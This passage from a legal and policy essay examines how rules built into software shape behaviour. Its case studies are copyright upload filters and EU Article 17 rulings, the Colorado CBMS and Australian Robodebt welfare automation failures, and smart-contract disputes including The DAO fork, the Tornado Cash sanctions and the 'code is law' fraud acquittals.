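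A quarter of the video sites and a tenth of the image sites filtered material on upload. Half the video sites removed infringing material after a complaint, compared with an eighth of the image sites. Every video site that removed something told the uploader, but only 11% of image sites did. Some sites also took down lawful material just because somebody asked. Web users in one small country therefore faced quite different copyright rules depending on the site, and had no practical way of knowing it.

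A university ethics committee approved the experiment, and the scholars told the platforms about it afterwards, but they still had to consider whether they were breaking the law. To test a filter properly, a researcher has to upload something infringing, which requires the copyright owner's consent. The upload may also breach the site's terms of service, laws against computer intrusion or section 1201 itself. The rules that protect these systems from pirates can therefore also deter researchers from measuring how often the systems make mistakes. The AI researchers who lost their case in 2024 had faced the same obstacle.

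### A court sets conditions

The European Union went further than the United States and made large sharing platforms liable for what their users upload. Under Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, a platform can avoid liability only if it makes best efforts to obtain licences, to keep out works that their owners have identified, and to prevent removed works from being uploaded again. The article does not mention filters. It also requires that users remain able to post quotations, criticism, parody and pastiche.

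Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to strike down the filtering duties, objecting that algorithms would block lawful speech before anyone had seen it. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that the duties limited freedom of expression but upheld them because the directive contained enough safeguards. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the judges saw no current alternative to automatic recognition and filtering. The EU had in effect ordered upload filters without naming them. This is close to the indirect regulation that worried Lessig, except that here a government sued and a court made the requirement explicit.

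The CJEU then ruled out measures that block lawful content at upload, and held that a filter which cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful material is incompatible with freedom of expression. Copyright owners must first supply the information that identifies their works. A platform also doesn't have to block an upload if it would need to make its own legal assessment to decide whether the content is unlawful. Users can complain after a block, and a person has to review the decision, but the court did not treat this appeal route as permission to block first and check later.

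These limits reverse the usual burden. Most built-in rules let the machine's decision stand in a doubtful case until somebody appeals, whereas under this judgment the material should stay online. But "adequately" is a standard too, and the judges gave no error rate, so somebody still has to translate it into a program. Germany did so in a 2021 law. A clip will normally stay up while any complaint is decided if it uses no more than 15 seconds of a film or song, takes less than half of the work, combines it with other material and earns the uploader no significant money. This rule is easy to program, and a parliament voted on it. Its numerical limits are also arbitrary, as any such limits must be. A parody that uses 16 seconds of a song may be lawful, but the uploader has to mark it as permitted to get the same protection.

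In April 2026 the CJEU decided how far one of these protected uses, pastiche, extends. The case began with a two-second sample from the German band Kraftwerk in a 1997 hip-hop track. According to *Pelham II* (2026), the exception covers works that evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and that use its characteristic elements in an artistic or creative dialogue. It is enough that a person who knows the original would recognise the dialogue. Sampling can qualify, though Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* cautions that the ruling also adds conditions that may limit how much artists gain. The ruling makes the exception harder to build into filters. Fingerprinting is very good at finding two seconds of Kraftwerk, but a match doesn't show whether the use is pastiche or infringement, so better fingerprinting will also catch more pastiches.

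Another case concerns the licences that platforms must seek. Rosati (2026) reports in *AG Emiliou advises CJEU to rule that OCSSPs' authorization under Article 17* that an adviser to the court recommended in March that these licences also cover the copies on a platform's servers. Users would then not need their own permission, but this would not change the conditions on blocking. The European Commission is also reviewing the directive and held a public consultation in May and June 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026).

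### The five questions

**Who wrote the rule in its working form?** Companies wrote it in every case except the German thresholds. Film studios and electronics firms agreed on what a DVD player may do, and Congress only made it illegal to bypass those limits. YouTube's engineers decide how close a match has to be, and each rights holder decides what happens after a match. Nobody voted on either decision, but it is no secret who makes them, and an uploader who receives a claim can see the claimant's name.

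Creators can see what an upload filter does to their videos, but they can't see the rule it applies. When Viacom sued YouTube for a billion dollars, it asked for the source code, and in 2008 the judge refused. Perel and Elkin-Koren discuss the ruling as one of the barriers to scrutiny. An individual creator is even less likely to get access. Creators swap theories about how many seconds of a song they can use, and EFF observes that their livelihoods depend on guessing correctly.

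**Can anyone decline to apply the rule?** Nobody can waive the lock on a DVD. On YouTube, a claimant can release a Content ID claim, but the claimant is also the one who profits from refusing. YouTube's staff can step in too, though it helps to have contacts there. New York University's law school once posted a panel discussion about how experts compare songs in copyright trials, and Content ID flagged the songs played in it. The school's copyright specialists could not work out from YouTube's published rules what would happen if they disputed every claim and lost, and got an answer only through private contacts at the company.

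People have challenged copyright locks and upload filters through lawsuits, petitions, disputes and ridicule. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines videos in which creators complain publicly about the claims against them. These videos are one of the main ways creators push back against a far more powerful platform, though they work better for someone with a million subscribers. Wu's prediction also holds up well for locks. Software for copying DVDs has been easy to find since 1999, so people willing to break section 1201 had little reason to campaign against it. Universities were unwilling to break it, so they had to send lawyers to Washington.

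Film lecturers waited eight years after the DMCA passed for their first exemption. Poland's case took three years and clarified a rule without removing it. The fastest correction took less than two years and involved a lock that annoyed many people. In October 2012 the Librarian of Congress declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock new mobile phones to use them with another network. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and Congress restored the exemption by statute in 2014.

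That episode supports Grant's idea that strict enforcement makes enemies fast, but Content ID has lasted since 2007 while making billions of claims a year, probably because it seldom blocks videos. A phone locked to one network stops its owner from using it as she wants, whereas a typical Content ID claim leaves the video up and redirects the money it earns. The conditions in the Polish case concern blocking, so they offer less protection to a creator whose video stays up but earns her nothing.

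## Automated welfare decisions in Colorado and Australia

Content ID enforces rules that YouTube chose, but software that automates welfare payments should only apply rules that a legislature has already written. The software used in Colorado and Australia applied rules that differed from the law. Most of the differences in Colorado look like mistakes, while those in Australia arose because officials wanted a cheaper way to find debts.

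### Nine hundred wrong rules

In September 2004, Colorado's welfare offices began using the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS). It works out who qualifies for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and how much each person should get. The state had tried it for twenty days in a few counties. Danielle Citron reviewed the state's records of corrections in *Technological Due Process* (2008) and found that programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules by April 2007. CBMS produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

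One of the 900 rules concerned drug convictions. Under a Colorado statute, a drug conviction does not disqualify anyone from food stamps "unless misuse of food stamp benefits is part of the court findings". CBMS cut off people with past drug problems regardless. A man with an old conviction for possessing cocaine could lose his food stamps even though he had never misused them and still qualified by law. Programmers corrected the rule in February 2007.

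Nobody seems to have recorded how the mistake got in. Citron's public records request produced the corrections but no notes on the programmers' reasoning. Her general explanations are that programmers rarely know much about welfare policy, prefer yes-or-no questions, and find exceptions tedious to encode. For example, federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, but it has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, so programmers may be tempted to encode only the three-month limit. Even careful programmers given the same law can write programs that produce different results.

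CBMS denied Medicaid to pregnant women who were entitled to it and gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The federal government sought more than $10 million from Colorado for overpaid food stamps. These overpayments suggest that the state was not secretly trying to save money.

### Rules that nobody announced

American administrative law protects people in two ways. When an agency decides one person's case, it must give that person its reasons and a chance to answer them, often at a hearing. When it makes a rule for everyone, separate hearings are impractical, so it must usually publish the proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to them, a process called notice and comment. Citron argued that programmers were making rules without this process. A programmer who leaves out the exception after "unless" in a food-stamp rule changes the law for every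 recipient in the state without giving the public a chance to object.

Citron argues that a bug can count as a rule even if nobody meant to adopt it, because American courts look at what an agency does. One federal appeals court treated an informal policy statement as a binding rule because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases, and a program follows its own rules in every case.

Citron's argument fits some of Colorado's errors better than others. Denying Medicaid to pregnant women broke federal law, so correcting that error needed no public consultation, and Citron accepts that agencies can fix such mistakes without it. But caseworkers who recorded that someone was homeless also had to enter in CBMS whether the person was a "beggar". No federal or state policy called for this, and many caseworkers were appalled, but somebody must have decided to include it. The question probably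 wouldn't have survived if the state had first had to publish and defend it.

For individual cases, Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. CBMS kept none, so a woman it did not classify as homeless could not find out whether the caseworker had misunderstood her situation or the program had applied the law incorrectly. Citron also wants agencies to warn hearing officers about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even against other evidence, and to require them to explain in writing how much they relied on the computer.

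She would also change how American courts decide whether extra procedure is worth its cost. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the program, and a claimant stands to lose $3,000 in benefits. A court that considers only that one claim will refuse to pay for the expert. But if a fault in the program would cost 1,000 other people the same amount, finding it protects another $3 million in benefits, and the programmers have to repair it only once.

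Instead of notice and comment, agencies would publish their source code and set up boards through which the public could comment on a system's design. They would run test cases written by independent policy experts before launching a system and whenever the law changed. People would still make decisions that call for judgment. Testing seems the most useful of these remedies. A single test case, an imaginary applicant with an old drug conviction and no finding of misuse, would have exposed Colorado's error without the tester having to read any code.

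The imaginary applicants do have to be varied enough. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' visits to disabled people with an algorithm that assessed how much care they needed. The algorithm cut an amputee's home care because he had "no foot problems".

All these remedies assume that the agency wants its program to follow the law and will correct it when someone shows that it doesn't. Citron named Australia as a country that already expected audit trails, and the Australian government had published guidance on automating decisions lawfully eight years before it launched Robodebt.

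### How averaging created debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, while the tax office had its own figures, often a single total for a long period. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used an automated system to compare the two. Justice Beach (2026) explained the method, known as income averaging, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The system assumed that the person had earned the tax office's figure evenly over the period, then compared the resulting fortnightly income with what the person had reported.

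A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn $100 before losing 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. Mia has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, truthfully reports no income, and receives $500 each fortnight. She then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight, leaves the benefit, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

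| While Mia received the benefit | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Mia owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of $5,850. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide.

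A mismatch like Mia's is a reasonable basis for checking her file. But under Robodebt, the department asked her to explain the mismatch and, if she didn't provide enough information, decided that she owed the money. A government normally has to prove a debt it claims, but Robodebt made recipients prove they owed nothing, for periods as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry. Someone might need payslips from a café job she had left five years earlier. The department collected the debts by cutting later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

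According to Beach, the government raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people went without food, and some killed themselves after receiving a debt notice.

### What the lawyers had said

Government lawyers warned before the scheme began that averaging might not be lawful. In late 2014, the Department of Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. In-house lawyers there replied that the law required the government to consider a person's actual income in each fortnight. Policy staff agreed and added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

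In February 2015, officials advised ministers in writing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the advice on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the legal change. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. Its drafters had not mentioned averaging and had falsely written that the government would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet approved the proposal, and the May budget included a package of welfare measures that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

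Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled colleagues while they prepared that proposal, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. So the program's conflict with the law began in a Cabinet paper, before anyone had to write the code.

### Four years of objections

Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, had been hearing from distressed constituents about Robodebt. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, Wilkie (2023) recalls that in 2016 he complained about the scheme in public, to ministers and to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Ombudsman opened an investigation in early 2017. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the investigation.

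People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. By 2017, its members were rejecting averaging as proof of a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that they did so many times. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private, and each ruling settled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal to the second tier, where it would have risked a public defeat. Beach thought it had certainly become clear by 2017 that the scheme was unlawful, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

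A case in the Federal Court finally forced the government to concede. Deanna Amato had a robodebt of A$2,754 that she didn't know about because the letters had gone to her old address. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department treated her silence as a failure to explain, added a penalty and seized her tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid represented her and asked the court to decide whether any of this was lawful.

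In mid-November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts by averaging alone, according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). It then avoided a hearing by writing to the court, days before the scheduled date, to concede that Amato's debt was unlawful, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported. On 27 November the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Amato had already received her refund, so she was awarded A$92.06 in interest and her legal costs.

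By then other recipients had started a class action, filed on 19 November 2019, which covered about 648,000 people, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In May 2020 the government promised to refund the debts, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a further A$112 million, mostly interest on the money the government had taken. The claimants had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but they had not seen many of the documents that could prove it.

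A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. Using its power to demand evidence, the commission uncovered the early legal advice and thousands of other documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The documents reopened the class action. In September 2024, two of its members sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that they could bring a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew or recklessly disregarded that they were acting unlawfully and were likely to cause harm. The government agreed a new settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that it provides A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000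 registered claimants. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without further evidence, or apply for more by proving their losses. If a robodebt contributed to someone's death, close relatives who became mentally ill as a result can also claim. The scheme began in 2015, and the last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028.

The inquiry into individual officials was even slower. In July 2023, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined to investigate in June 2024, then reversed its decision and published its findings in March 2026. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but none by the other four, who included Morrison. The NACC did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions could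 not be used as evidence at a criminal trial.

### Were officials to blame, or the software?

Officials chose income averaging, hid it from Cabinet, ignored the tribunal and misled the Ombudsman. The software only did the division they specified, which a clerk could have done by hand. Beach therefore blamed ministers and public servants, and called the scheme a fiasco in public administration. A government could have used the same program lawfully to select files for a person to check.

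Officials were responsible for the unlawful rule, so Robodebt is a poor example of programmers distorting the law. It is a good example of what had worried Lessig, because automation let the government apply that rule to so many people without needing many officials to cooperate. If caseworkers had had to examine each file and decide that the person owed the money, many would have noticed that people like Mia had been unemployed for half the year. Some would presumably have gone along with it, as officials often do. But examining 433,000 files would also have cost a great deal, and the scheme was expected to save so much money because nobody had to do it.

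### The five questions

State programmers wrote the rules that Colorado's system applied, as tables for software built by a private company, EDS. No individual was held responsible for any of the 900 errors. In Australia, the public learned which officials had shaped the scheme only after a Royal Commission and an anti-corruption inquiry.

Neither group of recipients could see the rule. People in Colorado might receive a notice stating only that they were ineligible, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. In Australia, even Whiteford, an expert who warned about averaging in 2017, had trouble believing what the department was doing. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that".

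Caseworkers in Colorado formally had discretion, since they reviewed the program's results and issued the final decisions. Citron blames automation bias for how little their review helped. But caseworkers did resist in one way, by entering false information to make the program produce the right answer, which was the only way they could follow the law. Officials eventually published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Hildebrandt's doubts about human reviewers seem justified here. In Australia, ministers and senior officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but none of them did for more than four years.

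People challenged both systems in court, and in Australia they also appealed to a tribunal. Each tribunal appeal helped only the person who brought it, much like the radar detector in Wu's example. Those who didn't appeal often paid money they didn't owe.

Errors were corrected slowly even when nobody defended the rule. CBMS wrongly applied income and asset limits to women with breast or cervical cancer who needed Medicaid. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, and programmers fixed it in March 2007. Robodebt lasted more than four years, although the public has turned against automatic fines much faster elsewhere. Whether strict enforcement soon makes powerful enemies, as Grant suggests, may depend on whom the rule affects. Robodebt affected people who had needed welfare, few of whom could afford a lawyer. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March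 2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

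## Smart contracts: The DAO and Tornado Cash

Australian ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time during its four years. Some developers of smart contracts, the blockchain programs that move money automatically, try to make sure that nobody, including themselves, can stop their programs.

### Why a smart contract can be impossible to change

Cohney and Hoffman, in *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks*, note that people may use such a program in place of a written contract. Suppose Ben rents a flat from Ana and pays a deposit of one ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a smart contract. The program will return the deposit to Ben when the lease ends, but will give it to Ana if the rent is ever late. One month the rent arrives ten minutes after the midnight deadline, so the program sends Ana the deposit. Most landlords would overlook the delay to keep a good tenant.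 CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2018) treats the loss of that option as a real expense, because people in business often waive small breaches to protect a relationship. Ana can still send the ether back, but Ben depends on her goodwill to recover it.

Thousands of computers maintain Ethereum. Each keeps a copy of the ledger, runs the programs on it and checks the results against the others'. When somebody deploys a smart contract, all of them store its code at an address, and Ethereum has no command for rewriting that code. If someone edits the copy on their own computer, the other computers will reject the results it produces.

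A programmer can plan for changes to a smart contract. For example, she can deploy a contract that passes every request to a second one, and let an administrator replace the second with a new version. She can also add an emergency stop. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) calls smart contracts strong or weak according to how hard they are to revoke or modify. An immutable contract, which nobody can change, is the strongest kind, and its designer has to choose to make it that way.

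Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright, two legal scholars, gave the fullest theory of such rules in *Blockchain and the Law* (2018). They call them *lex cryptographica*, after Reidenberg's lex informatica. Earlier built-in rules usually had a company behind them that a government could give orders to. When the Texas court wanted to disable millions of video recorders, it only had to order EchoStar to do it. A program on a blockchain may have no such company behind it. It keeps running as long as people somewhere in the world maintain the ledger, which the blockchain pays them to do. De Filippi and Wright argue that governments can still put pressure on the programmers, internet providers, whoever maintains the ledger, and the exchanges where people swap ether for dollars. But none of these people can necessarily change the rule.

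### The DAO and its missing ether

In April 2016, programmers linked to the German startup Slock.it launched The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". It was an investment fund without managers. People sent it ether and received tokens, which they could use to vote on which projects to fund. By the end of May it had collected about 12 million ether, worth around $150 million at the time and about a seventh of all the ether in existence.

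In law, an entire agreement is a document that contains the whole bargain, and Werbach and Cornell (2017) discuss smart contracts under that heading. The DAO's organisers took the idea literally. Their website explained the terms in English but said that the explanation was only educational and that the code took priority.

An investor who wanted to leave could move her share into a new "child" fund. A flaw in the code for this let a person withdraw the same share repeatedly. On 17 June 2016 somebody used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. The DAO's own rules locked the money in the child fund for at least 27 days, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

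A day later, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer claimed to have read the code, found a feature that rewarded people with extra ether for splitting off from The DAO, and used it. Nobody ever confirmed who wrote the letter, but its argument was hard to fault on The DAO's own terms, because the investors had agreed that the code was the contract and the code had allowed the withdrawals.

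Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed that the network's computers reject any transaction that moved The DAO's ether. He was also one of The DAO's curators, who vetted the addresses it could pay. Developers wrote the change but dropped it after researchers showed that attackers could use it to clog the network. Meanwhile, programmers on the investors' side exploited the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of an attacker's reach.

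That left a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that makes the new version of the ledger incompatible with the old one. The fork would move all of The DAO's ether, including what the attacker had taken, to a new contract that paid investors back. Supporters considered the withdrawal theft, and didn't want a thief to own more than 4% of a young currency. Opponents quoted Ethereum's website, which advertised programs that ran "exactly as programmed" with no possibility of "third party interference". They expected that if developers reversed one transaction, governments and other victims would ask them to reverse more.

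### Who decided on the fork

In July, ether owners could vote on the fork on a website called Carbonvote, where each ether counted as one vote. About 87% of the votes supported the fork. But the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether, so the votes in favour represented less than 5% of the currency. Nobody knows how many people cast them. People with money in The DAO could vote too, even though they stood to get it back if the fork went ahead.

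The vote was not binding. The developers of Ethereum's most popular software used the result to choose the default setting, which each person who ran a computer on the network could accept or reverse. The fork took place on 20 July. Roughly 85% of the miners, who at that time added new entries to the ledger in return for payment, moved to the new version.

The others kept using the old ledger, which they named Ethereum Classic. It still exists, and its supporters adopted "code is law" as their motto. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both ledgers. The investors got their money back only on Ethereum, because the attacker kept it on Ethereum Classic.

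The rule was supposed to be impossible to waive, but people waived it once enough of them wanted to. The process resembled ordinary politics: there were open letters, a campaign, a vote of doubtful quality, and a minority that refused to accept the result. People who lose an election normally have to live with the outcome, but this minority could continue with its own copy of the system.

The episode also shows how unequal this kind of leniency can be. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled shared code that many Ethereum wallets relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Nobody had stolen it, and a fork could have released it. In a vote the following April, holders of about 55% of the participating ether opposed a rescue, and the owners never got their money back. They had lost about half a percent of all ether, compared with a seventh for The DAO. Rescues have since been easier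 to get on smaller networks. Gnosis Chain forked to recover $9 million lost in a hack, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Someone who loses $5,000 to a bug has no realistic chance of a fork, so this kind of appeal mainly helps people whose losses are big enough to worry users across the network.

### Are smart contracts ambiguous?

Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, argues that The DAO shows how the meaning of every program depends on a social fact. A machine can run a program only after a community of programmers and users has agreed what the words of the programming language do. This challenges the assumption that code, unlike English, has a fixed meaning because a machine determines what it does.

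For example, in version 2 of the programming language Python, 7/2 produced 3 because division dropped the remainder. In version 3 it produces 3.5. A contract that divides seven coins between two people could therefore pay them different amounts depending on the version, even if nobody had changed the contract's code. On a blockchain, thousands of strangers have to agree on how to interpret code every time they update their software. They usually do, so it is easy to miss that contracts depend on this agreement.

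The DAO is the most famous controversy that *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* reviews. More than $150 million depended on which interpretation of the contract prevailed. After the fork, the same code existed at the same address on two ledgers, but the investors had their money on only one.

"Ambiguous" may be the wrong word for this, because nobody disagreed about what The DAO's code had done on 17 June. The fork moved the money without running or reinterpreting the code, much as a parliament might pass a law to return money that a court had correctly awarded to someone else. De Filippi and Wright could fairly reply that a contract people can set aside only by splitting the network is still far more rigid than one on paper. But Grimmelmann's main point still holds, because a smart contract is only as immutable as the community around it wants it to be. Even the purists who supported Ethereum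 Classic had to make such choices, and in 2017 they changed their own software to cap the number of coins it would ever create.

### Sanctions against a program

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who learns that an address belongs to Ben can see every payment he makes from it. Tornado Cash, which three developers launched in 2019, is a set of smart contracts that hides the link between a user's addresses. Users deposit fixed amounts, such as one ether, into a common pool. To withdraw the same amount later to a new address, a user supplies a mathematical proof that she made one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which one. People can use the service to hide donations from a hostile government, and thieves can use it equally well to hide stolen money.

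At first, Tornado Cash's developers could update its contracts. In May 2020 they permanently gave up that power by transferring it to an address that nobody controls. After that, they could not block a thief from using the contracts.

In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), blacklisted Tornado Cash. Officials said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The listing barred Americans from any dealings with Tornado Cash and covered its website as well as addresses on the blockchain (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2024).

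The contracts kept running. Somebody used them to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. Nobody can refuse a payment on Ethereum, so the recipients had arguably broken the law by receiving one. OFAC announced that it would not prioritize such cases, using discretion that a smart contract lacks.

The sanctions had more effect on the people and companies around Tornado Cash than on the contracts themselves. The website went offline, and GitHub, which hosted the developers' code, removed it. By late 2022, most new blocks of Ethereum transactions came through services that left out anything involving Tornado Cash. De Filippi and Wright had expected this kind of pressure on everyone around the code. But a transaction needs only one willing participant to add it to the ledger, so users who were prepared to wait could still get theirs through.

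Six users sued, lost in the district court and appealed. On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law that OFAC had relied on lets it block the "property" of foreigners. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that the immutable contracts aren't property because nobody can own them or stop others from using them. The judges accepted that criminals were exploiting Tornado Cash, but left it to Congress to update the 1977 statute. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

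The ruling gives designers a reason to give up control of their services, whereas Diver wanted them to build in oversight. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many blockchain organisations retain some power over their services, and that the court's reasoning probably wouldn't protect them. A developer who keeps an emergency stop to deal with bugs or block North Korean customers may therefore be easier to sanction than one who gives up all control.

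### Roman Storm's trial

Prosecutors pursued the developers instead. In 2023 they charged Roman Storm, one of the three who built Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm could not change the contracts, so much of the trial concerned what he did control, including the website most people used to access them. Prosecutors argued that he knew criminals were using the service and could have made it harder for them to do so. His lawyers replied that he had published a privacy tool and was not responsible for its misuse.

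In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges. In 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He appealed.

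These cases complicate the idea that immutable code puts a rule beyond the reach of law. Immutability protected the contracts from Treasury sanctions, but their developers could still go to prison for how other people used them.

### "Code is law" as a defence

Two American judges have acquitted people who took large sums by exploiting flaws in blockchain software. Supporters of "code is law", in the sense that whatever a program allows is legitimate, have celebrated both rulings, though neither judge endorsed that idea.

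In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading platform that ran on smart contracts. He traded with himself to raise the price of a token, then used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow other people's money, which he had no plan to repay. He called this a legal trading strategy. The platform's token holders voted to let him keep about $47 million if he returned the rest. That vote did not bind prosecutors, and a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

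Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the verdict in May 2025. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong place, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. According to DL News, the judge found that Mango Markets had no terms of service and did not require borrowers to promise repayment. Users just pressed a button labeled "borrow". He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, since the platform had measured its value automatically.

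Oddly, this reasoning implies that the more a platform automates its checks, the fewer lies its users have to tell. Fraud usually requires a false statement, such as an applicant's lie to a bank about what her house is worth. If a program checks the price itself, she doesn't have to state it.

Prosecutors appealed, and filed their arguments in December 2025. They said that "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide set out conditions for borrowers. They also argued that the code was not special, since banks use programs to approve loans too, and people at Mango Markets could change or pause theirs, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that Eisenberg's victory was also limited because the judge treated what the code allowed as relevant only to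 conduct on Mango Markets, not to the trades he used to move prices on other platforms.

The victims in the second case were Ethereum traders who ran bots to exploit other people's pending orders. When such a bot sees a large order, it buys first, which pushes up the price the customer pays, and sells immediately afterwards. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used a bug in a program called MEV-Boost to trap these bots and took $25 million from their owners in 12 seconds. The brothers acted as validators, who check transactions and add them to the ledger. Prosecutors charged them with a kind of fraud that The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* describes as new to the federal courts.

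Jurors heard three weeks of evidence in 2025 but could not agree on a verdict. They told the judge that the case had distressed them, and some had broken down in tears during deliberations, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026). On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, which rules out a retrial. She found that they had made no material misrepresentation. Toon's *Code is Law* (2026) quotes Clarke describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Prosecutors had relied on the idea that validators have a duty to behave honestly towards others. Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center had feared that this would let the government write its own code of conduct for Ethereum.

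Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime. Both acquittals depended on the absence of written rules. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and Ethereum had no terms of use or market regulations. A platform could quickly add such terms, and a legislature could create a new offence. The code determined what was allowed in these cases because nobody had written any other rules, which is much weaker than a principle that code overrides the law.

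People who exploit bugs can still be convicted. In October 2026 another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of stealing more than $53 million from an exchange, as Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reported. Prosecutors said he, too, had exploited software bugs. But his lawyers focused on whether the government could prove who was at the keyboard, according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*, so the verdict doesn't settle whether a "code is law" defense would have worked.

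### The five questions

The programmers of The DAO and Tornado Cash used their real names. Lessig had feared the opposite, that people would not know who wrote the rules. But knowing the programmers' names did little for users once the programmers could no longer correct their code, and it was most useful to prosecutors.

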